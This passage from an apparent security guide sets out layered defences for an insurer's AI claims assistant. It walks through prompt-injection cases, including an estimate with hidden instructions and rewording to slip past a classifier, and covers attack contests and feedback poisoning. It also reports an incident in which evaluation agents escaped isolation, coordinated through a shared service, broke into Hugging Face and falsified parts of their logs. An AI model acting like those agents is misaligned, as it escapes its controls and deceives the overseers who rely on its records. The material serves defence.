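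The repair leaves the model as easy to deceive as before. In the retest it would probably still request the change after about 3% of the emails, and the controller would hold each request. Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security has long dealt with flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Companies block known attacks and add other layers of protection. The researchers recommend recording the general weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. The insurer could then mark this finding as repaired while keeping prompt injection on its list of open risks.

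### What the numbers from a test mean

A low success rate can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At the 3% rate in the sample finding, the thief would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once with 50 emails.

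Testers often face the reverse problem, in which every attempt has failed and they want to know how high the true rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. A 1% rate still gives an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the true rate has to be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes roughly 5,800 failed attempts. In general, the insurer needs nearly 60 failed test attempts for every attempt it expects an attacker to make.

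Both formulas assume independent tries, which real tries often aren't. Suppose one wording in 100 always deceives the model and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who picks a new wording at random each time has a 63% chance. Other wordings work only occasionally because a model's output varies from run to run, so testers need both variety and repetition. The controller is an ordinary program that should treat identical requests identically, so sending it the same forbidden request 1,000 times amounts to little more than one test. This is why the script in the retest has to vary its requests.

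A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to attacks like those tested. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, none succeeded, which puts the upper bound at about 0.3% if those attacks were a random sample of what the model will face. But attackers choose their attacks and will avoid those known to fail. If the insurer's testers never hid instructions in a photograph of a damaged car, that route might work every time, and their results would be the same. More failed attacks of the kinds already tested would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to photographs. The test report should therefore list the routes that nobody tried.

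### Public competitions to attack AI agents

Contests that pay many people to attack the same systems can produce more varied attacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) held a large one in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 scenarios, in which agents with simulated tools handled tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make the agents break their rules, without knowing which model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed the attempts, and human experts could settle appeals.

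Gray Swan and its partners followed this with a competition limited to indirect prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). This time, a successful attack also had to stay hidden, meaning the agent's final reply to the user couldn't reveal the harmful action it had carried out. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

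| | 2025 competition | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Spread between models | All 22 failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour tested | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

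The similar rates don't show that agents made no progress, because the models and scenarios differed and the second competition set attackers a harder goal. The first competition's rate also depends on what is counted. The organisers reported 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain many attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks, the kind the insurer's mailbox is exposed to, and 5.7% for direct ones.

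The organisers also collected some of the best attacks from 2025 and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt made the models break their rules in 20–60% of the scenarios, and ten attempts made most models do so in nearly all of them. The attacks had already worked at least once, so someone starting from scratch would succeed less often. But attacks that beat the more robust models often beat the weaker ones too, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to deceive.

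The spread between models in the 2026 competition matters when choosing one. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 8 for an even chance of success against the weakest model and about 138 against the strongest. The strongest model therefore gives the insurer much more time to notice an attack, but a patient attacker can still make 138 attempts. The exact ranking is less certain than the spread, because a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off.

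Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers more information than a stranger normally has, including the earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for. They describe their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies might do better. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

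All 13 models are now old. The organisers have kept running the competition with new models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that pays people to find indirect injections that work on agents inside software that companies use. This is closer to a system test than the earlier contests with simulated tools.

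### AI systems as penetration testers

AI agents can also do penetration testing. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a live university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, divides the work among several agents and checks each finding before submitting it. It found nine real vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Most of the other AI agents did worse than most of the professionals.

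One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Nine of its 11 submissions (about 82%) were valid. It raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble using graphical interfaces. The test involved only ten people on one network, so the result shows that an AI tester could compete with professionals in 2025 but doesn't establish exactly where it ranked.

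A year later, AISI tested newer models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate route for an attacker to find, but Zero Energy didn't. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The models started with a computer on the network but no company account, and had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help.

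| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the defences worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. In April 2026, the best model in AISI's tests had completed a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, in only three of ten attempts.

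*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

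These conditions weaken any claim about how a real company would fare, but not the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The tests may also understate what the models can do, since AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. With only 12 runs, a perfect success record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, by the same calculation as for failed attacks.

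The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't closely match what is difficult for a model.

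At these prices, the insurer could test the network around its assistant after every major change instead of once a year. It would still need people to check the findings and decide which ones matter to customers. An AI tester might not find the missing rule about contact details, because finding it requires understanding how the insurer pays claims, and neither ARTEMIS nor Zero Energy tested such knowledge. The insurer should also assume that some attackers will get similar tools, even though the companies that offer the strongest models restrict their use for hacking.

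### Why a test needs containment

An AI agent used for penetration testing may attack systems outside the agreed scope. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws when the agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they shared an internal software-installation service that had internet access. They used it to leave messages for one another and reach outside systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have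 grown out of efforts to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. The counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable.

The design of the test contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Some were unintentionally impossible. Agents that couldn't succeed by permitted means kept going and tried increasingly risky ones. An AI tester should therefore have a limit on time and spending, and be told that "no way in found" is an acceptable result.

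Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July and resumed testing. It began stopping the runs on 19 July, more than three weeks after the alert. Staff who have to decide in the moment whether strange behaviour is serious may well let an expensive test continue. The insurer can avoid this by setting stopping conditions in advance, starting with any attempt to contact a system outside the scope, and having software end the run automatically when one is met.

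The insurer should run an AI tester on the copy of its service that contains invented claims, using credentials that work nowhere else. The tester's computer should have no route to the live service or the open internet, and the insurer should check each shared service on its network as carefully as a direct connection. If the model runs at an outside provider, a gateway can allow traffic only to that provider. Another system should record what the tester does, in a place the tester can't reach, because an agent's own log isn't reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it examined.

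OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and spending much more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Its technical report on the break-in also includes plans to improve alignment, or training models to act as their developers intend. A customer such as the insurer can't retrain the model it uses as a tester, so it depends on containment, monitoring and a quick way to stop the test.

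### Cybersecurity testing and wider social testing

Testers disagree about whether AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues argue that it should, because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether it is in the model or in ordinary software. Conventional red teams also have established ways to agree on permission, imitate a realistic attacker and report flaws responsibly. Sinha and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own bug bounties. On that view, cybersecurity rules could hold AI testing back while the field is changing quickly.

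Majumdar and colleagues argue for a broader form of red teaming that begins before anyone builds the system. They trace the practice to military war games, where its purpose was to challenge a plan's assumptions. At the insurer, the red team would first ask whether the claims department needs an AI assistant at all. Later rounds would examine the design, the data, the running service and its eventual retirement, with lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists working alongside engineers.

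The two positions overlap. Both call for testing the whole system, and Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists when social harms are in scope. Microsoft's red team already does both kinds of work. Its 2025 cases include a chatbot's replies to a distressed user as well as the flaw in the video service. The cybersecurity approach is stronger against theft and fraud, where testers can prove success by receiving a file they shouldn't have, but less useful when people disagree about what counts as a failure. If both kinds of team tested the same system, comparing their findings would show how much each one misses.

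Common standards would help buyers of either kind of test. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second for cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests. Even so, a specification that required testers to state their scope, the number of attempts and the routes they did not try would help the insurer compare two offers.

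Even an excellent penetration test would miss some of the insurer's risks. The assistant might give worse answers to customers who write poor English, or handlers might stop reading its drafts before sending them. The insurer can check the first by taking several hundred questions with known answers, having people rewrite them as less fluent customers would, and comparing the error rates. It can check the second by adding a few faulty drafts to the handlers' queue, as it does with invented approval requests.

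## How the controls work together in a running system

Each message to the claims assistant passes through most of these controls in turn. Following a thief's email through them shows what each one contributes. An honest customer's question illustrates their combined drawbacks.

### A malicious email, from arrival to attempted theft

A thief finds a discarded letter with a policyholder's name and claim number. From a new email account, the thief asks the claims department for an update and attaches a three-page repair estimate. The thief has hidden instructions in the estimate for the assistant to replace the email address on the claim with the thief's, then send the whole file.

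| Control | What it examines | What it misses | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender limits | Sender's address, file size, messages sent that day | One small email from a new address looks ordinary | The email, marked as coming from an unknown sender |
| Injection classifier | The email and each page of the estimate | The thief has reworded the instructions until a free guard model stopped flagging them | All the text, with a low score |
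| Search permissions | The claim number in the email | The sender isn't the policyholder | The policy library and that one claim file |
| (The model itself) | The question, the hidden text and the file, in one prompt | Some of the instructions come from a thief | A request to change the address, and a reply containing the file |
| Output classifier | The reply, as the model writes it | A polite letter about a claim contains nothing forbidden | The reply |
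| Groundedness check | Each statement in the reply | Nothing, since every statement is true | The reply |
| Data loss prevention | Account number and medical details | Nothing, since they belong to the owner of the claim | The reply |
| Validation | The form of both requests | Both have the right form | Both requests |
| Controller | The action, the claim and the address on file | The reason for the requests | The reply, to the old address; it holds the address change for a handler |

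The handler phones the policyholder on the number already on file, and she says she didn't ask for any change. She also receives an unexpected email about her claim, but the thief receives nothing.

Three of the controls that let the reply or the requests through were working correctly, because the statements were true, the data belonged to the claim and the requests were in the right form. Counting controls therefore overstates the protection. Of the eight here, only the two classifiers looked for signs of an attack, and only the controller's rules could stop this attack. If the developers had forgotten the rule about contact details, as in the sample penetration test, the next reply would have gone to the thief, although the search permissions would still have limited the loss to one file.

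### What the controls cost an honest customer

A signed-in customer asks when the insurer will pay for her burst pipe. The table reuses the earlier estimates for the injection check and false DLP alerts. The other figures are invented, including the assumption that a fifth of the correct replies flagged by the groundedness check fail again after a rewrite.

| Control | Average extra delay | Extra computing (main model's reply = 100) | Honest messages sent to an employee each day |
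|---|---|---|---|
| Injection check, with a second check on 5% of messages | 0.1 seconds | 2 | 245 |
| DLP, with two detectors | 0.1 seconds | 3 | 299 |
| Groundedness check, with one rewrite | 1 second | 20 | 200 |
| Permissions, validation and controller | Almost none | Almost none | Few |
| Total | 1.2 seconds | 25 | About 744 |

The customer has about a 1.5% chance of having to wait for an employee, but the software never refuses her outright. If employees spend two minutes on each of the 744 messages, the work takes about 25 hours a day and, at $30 an hour, costs about $740. If the main model costs one cent per reply, all the extra computing costs $125 a day. On these figures, the insurer would save more by reducing false flags than by finding cheaper guard models.

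The delay matters more in chat than the table shows. If the groundedness check has to read the whole reply, the customer sees nothing while the model writes, which might add another four seconds to the wait. Such a delay hardly matters in email, so the insurer can run slower and stricter checks on the mailbox, which is also the channel open to strangers.

### When several checks miss the same attack

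Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three checks for a shared reason, while each check still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss a share $m$ of the other attacks, where $0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10$, so $m$ is about 0.053. The share that gets through is

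$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5%. With 50 attacks a day, that means two or three successes a day instead of one every 20 days. A fourth check with the same weakness would still let 5% through. If the insurer instead cut the shared failures from 5% to 1%, only about 1.1% would get through, even if each check still missed 10% overall. These sums assume that attackers don't know about the shared weakness. One who discovers it can use it every time.

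Guards built on the same base model or trained on the same public collection of attacks probably miss some of the same attacks. The checks may also depend on one program that extracts text from documents. If that program skips words inside a photograph but the main model can read them, instructions in the photograph reach the model unchecked.

An intruder can also disable several controls at once. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the automated system that installs new versions. The attacker could install a poisoned model, alter the test records so the model seems to have passed, turn off the guardrails and silence the alerts.

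Few published experiments count how often two defences miss the same attack, but some results are relevant. In Wu and colleagues' test, simple ciphers sharply lowered the scores of the two best guards, which suggests they share a weakness. Anthropic's probe and classifier, however, tend to make different mistakes. Controls that work in different ways may combine better still. In Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL, the policy checks stopped the few attacks that got past the separation of planner and reader.

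The insurer can measure the overlap in its own system by sending the same 1,000 test attacks through each check separately. If three checks each miss 100 and the misses are independent, about one attack should get past all three. If 50 get past, staff should look for what those 50 have in common.

### What to log and how long to keep it

Investigators can reconstruct the thief's email attack only if the insurer has recorded each step. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging detection thresholds and other settings that affect a running model. For AI used in cyber defence, it also recommends logging the request, the response and whether the response matched policy. These records would be useful for the claims assistant too. The draft suggests monitoring an AI system's network traffic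 separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI started an event.

For each message, the insurer could record:

- the time, the sender and the claim;
- the versions of the model, system prompt, search index and guards;
- the identifiers of the retrieved passages;
- each check's score;
- each tool request and the controller's decision.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, also recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. Without this log, staff might spend days looking for an attack when a colleague's edit caused the problem.

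Recording the full text of every message would create a serious privacy risk. The assistant handles more than 18 million messages a year, so the log would soon contain far more private text than the 20,000 claims in the fine-tuning data. The insurer could keep the record above for a year, but store the full text separately, encrypt it and delete it after 30 days. If a planted estimate arrived in March and took effect in May, the full text of the March messages would already be deleted, but investigators could still use the passage identifiers to find the estimate in the claim file.

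Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to scan logs for unusual events and having people confirm the findings. The logs contain text from attackers, so an injection that works on the assistant can also work on the model that reads the logs. That model should have no tools except a way to send its findings to staff.

### Signs of an attack or a decline in quality

Some events should be so rare that staff investigate every one. Examples are an attempt to send a file to a forbidden address, the use of a canary token, and a gap in the log. Other events happen all day, and staff should look for changes in how often they occur.

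By the earlier estimates, the groundedness check flags 1,044 replies a day, of which 45 contain real errors. If the flags are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly its square root, or 32. Doubling the assistant's error rate would add about 45 flags a day, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size. Over a week it would add 315 flags, compared with a standard deviation of about 85, so the change would be noticeable.

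Real counts vary more than this because storms and holidays affect the number of claims, so the insurer should also run its set of questions with known answers every night. The questions stay the same, so a drop in the score points to a change in the assistant rather than in what customers are asking.

### Keeping the monitor outside the agent's reach

If the assistant could edit its log or change an alert threshold, a planted instruction could make it hide the attack. An assistant can also falsify its records without an attacker telling it to. METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had falsified parts of some of their own records.

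In the claims assistant, the controller should write the log, since every action has to pass through it. It should send each entry to a server with separate administrators, using a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The assistant should have no login on that server. The server should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving, because an intruder who can't edit the log may try to block new entries.

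The system that installs new versions needs the same separation. If one account can replace the model, switch off the guards and change the alerts, an intruder who steals that account can carry out the whole chain that Batzolis and colleagues describe.

### Responding to an incident

If the rule about contact details was missing and three claim files went to a thief, the insurer should already have written and practised a plan for this.

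1. **Contain the attack.** A handler uses a switch that stops the controller from carrying out the assistant's requests, so the assistant can only write drafts. Megas and colleagues point out that AI-initiated incidents can move faster than people, so the handler shouldn't need a manager's approval. Staff then save copies of the logs, settings and search index before changing anything else.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The insurer replaces the assistant's credentials for the database and mail server, and any key that has appeared in a prompt. Stopping the assistant doesn't stop a thief from using a key that it has already revealed.
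3. **Restore a known good state.** The right remedy depends on what the attacker changed. Here the insurer corrects the three addresses, removes the planted estimates from the search index and adds the missing rule. An older model would be just as easy to deceive, so going back to one wouldn't help.
4. **Notify the people affected.** The insurer tells the three policyholders what the thief received and warns them about likely fraud. Privacy law may also require it to inform a regulator. If an outside provider runs part of the system, the provider may have evidence or other customers at risk.
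5. **Add a test.** The three emails, along with many variations, join the tests that the insurer runs before every release.

If someone has poisoned the model or the index, restoring an earlier copy helps only if that copy predates the poisoning. If a document was planted in March, a backup from April is no use. The provenance record should show when the document arrived. Megas and colleagues recommend keeping backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files, and checking them for poisoning before use. In the worst case, the insurer has to retrain the model.

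### How feedback can carry an attack into training

The insurer may want to fine-tune the next version on conversations that customers rated highly. Suppose customers rate 100,000 conversations highly and the insurer picks 20,000 of them at random. A dishonest claimant coaxes the assistant into recommending full payment, uses the same odd phrase each time and gives every answer the top rating. If the claimant does this in 450 conversations, about 90 can be expected to enter the training set. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with no more examples than that, although a different behaviour might take more.

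The injection classifier may not flag any of these conversations, because the harm comes only after training. Limiting each customer to five training examples would force the attacker to use at least 18 accounts. The insurer could also ignore ratings and train only on letters that experienced staff wrote or corrected. Drafts that handlers approve without reading are a poor substitute, because training on them passes the current model's mistakes to the next one.

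Batzolis and colleagues divide this feedback loop among the collection of feedback, the choice of training data and the process that connects them, rather than giving it its own stage. At the insurer, a different team might run each part, and each might assume that another had checked the data. ETSI requires organisations to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback.

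### Standards and legal duties in December 2026

NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For each of these areas, it proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for every security outcome. For securing AI systems, logging has priority 1 and backups have priority 2.

The profile is voluntary and unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still described the comments as under review and listed no later draft. The profile's new name follows a 29 September 2026 executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

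NIST's control overlays are meant to be more specific. They select and adapt controls from NIST's large security catalogue for particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants and single agents. By 20 October 2026, NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the insurer can't yet use an overlay written for a system like its own.

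ETSI adopted its standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. The standard requires ("shall") operators to log system and user actions, tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and maintain and test an incident plan. It only recommends ("should") that they use independent security testers and make sure they can restore a known good state. The insurer would be unwise to treat either recommendation as optional, since an incident plan is of little use without a clean copy to restore.

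Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, these systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy. The article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

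The EU postponed these rules in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that handles claims for burst pipes probably falls outside it. If the insurer used the same system to price health insurance, Article 15 would apply.

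Harmonised standards are supposed to make compliance easier, because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the matching requirements. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared. The draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft on logging. ETSI's standard is useful in the meantime, but following it doesn't give the insurer this legal presumption.

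The EU's Cyber Resilience Act had an effect sooner. Constantin writes that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers products, not the way a company deploys an agent. A company that sells guardrail software might have to report a flaw in it, but this law wouldn't require the insurer to report that it had given its own assistant too much access.

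### Who is responsible for what

ETSI assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain it. Data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of the data, form a separate group. The insurer belongs to all three because it fine-tunes the model, runs the assistant and owns the claim files. If a small broker rented the finished assistant from the insurer, the duties might divide like this:

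| Task | Model provider | Application builder (the insurer) | Business customer (the broker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Records training sources and publishes hashes | Checks the hashes, tests the model and vets its own training data | Asks for the test results and what they leave out |
| Known weaknesses | Tells the builder about threats it can't fix | Designs controls around them and warns the broker | Trains staff in what the assistant can't do safely |
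| Access | Protects the weights and any hosted service | Limits tools, searches and credentials | Chooses who has an account and removes people who leave |
| Monitoring | Watches its hosted service for misuse | Runs the logs and alarms | Reports odd replies and reviews held requests |
| Incidents | Supplies a fix or a safe earlier version | Contains the attack, restores the service and tells the broker | Tells its own clients, and regulators where the law requires it |

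Prompt injection shows why the second row matters. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about security threats the developers can't resolve, and requires operators to pass this information on to users. If a provider advertises its model's resistance to injection but doesn't publish how often attacks still succeed, the builder has to guess how strict the controller must be.

The broker can't inspect the model or the controller, so its contract with the insurer should give the broker access to test reports and set a deadline for reporting incidents. The contract should also specify who can switch the assistant off at night.

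### An order of work for a small team

A team of two or three people can't build everything at once. It could start with the decisions that are hardest to reverse and the controls that work even when nobody recognises an attack:

1. Remove personal data from the fine-tuning set and record where each example came from, or postpone fine-tuning. Correcting this later means training the model again.
2. Launch the assistant as a drafting tool, with handlers sending every reply. Before allowing it to act, build the controller, narrow tools and temporary credentials, and require a phone call for changes to payout accounts and contact details.
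3. Apply each customer's permissions before the search, and keep fraud files in a separate index.
4. Send logs to a server that the assistant can't control, set an alarm for forbidden requests and practise using the off switch.
5. Fix the versions of the model and its libraries, check their hashes and keep a tested backup.
6. Add the groundedness check, then the injection and DLP detectors. Let each detector log its flags for a few weeks before it can hold a message.
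7. Pay outside testers to attack the whole system, and repeat the tests after major changes.

Detectors come late because they need thresholds, test data and people to review their flags. A team whose assistant is already live could reasonably switch on a ready-made guardrail first and then limit the assistant's access. Switching on the guardrail may take only an afternoon. If the assistant only answers general questions from the policy library, the groundedness check should come first, because a wrong answer is then the most likely way for the assistant to harm a customer.
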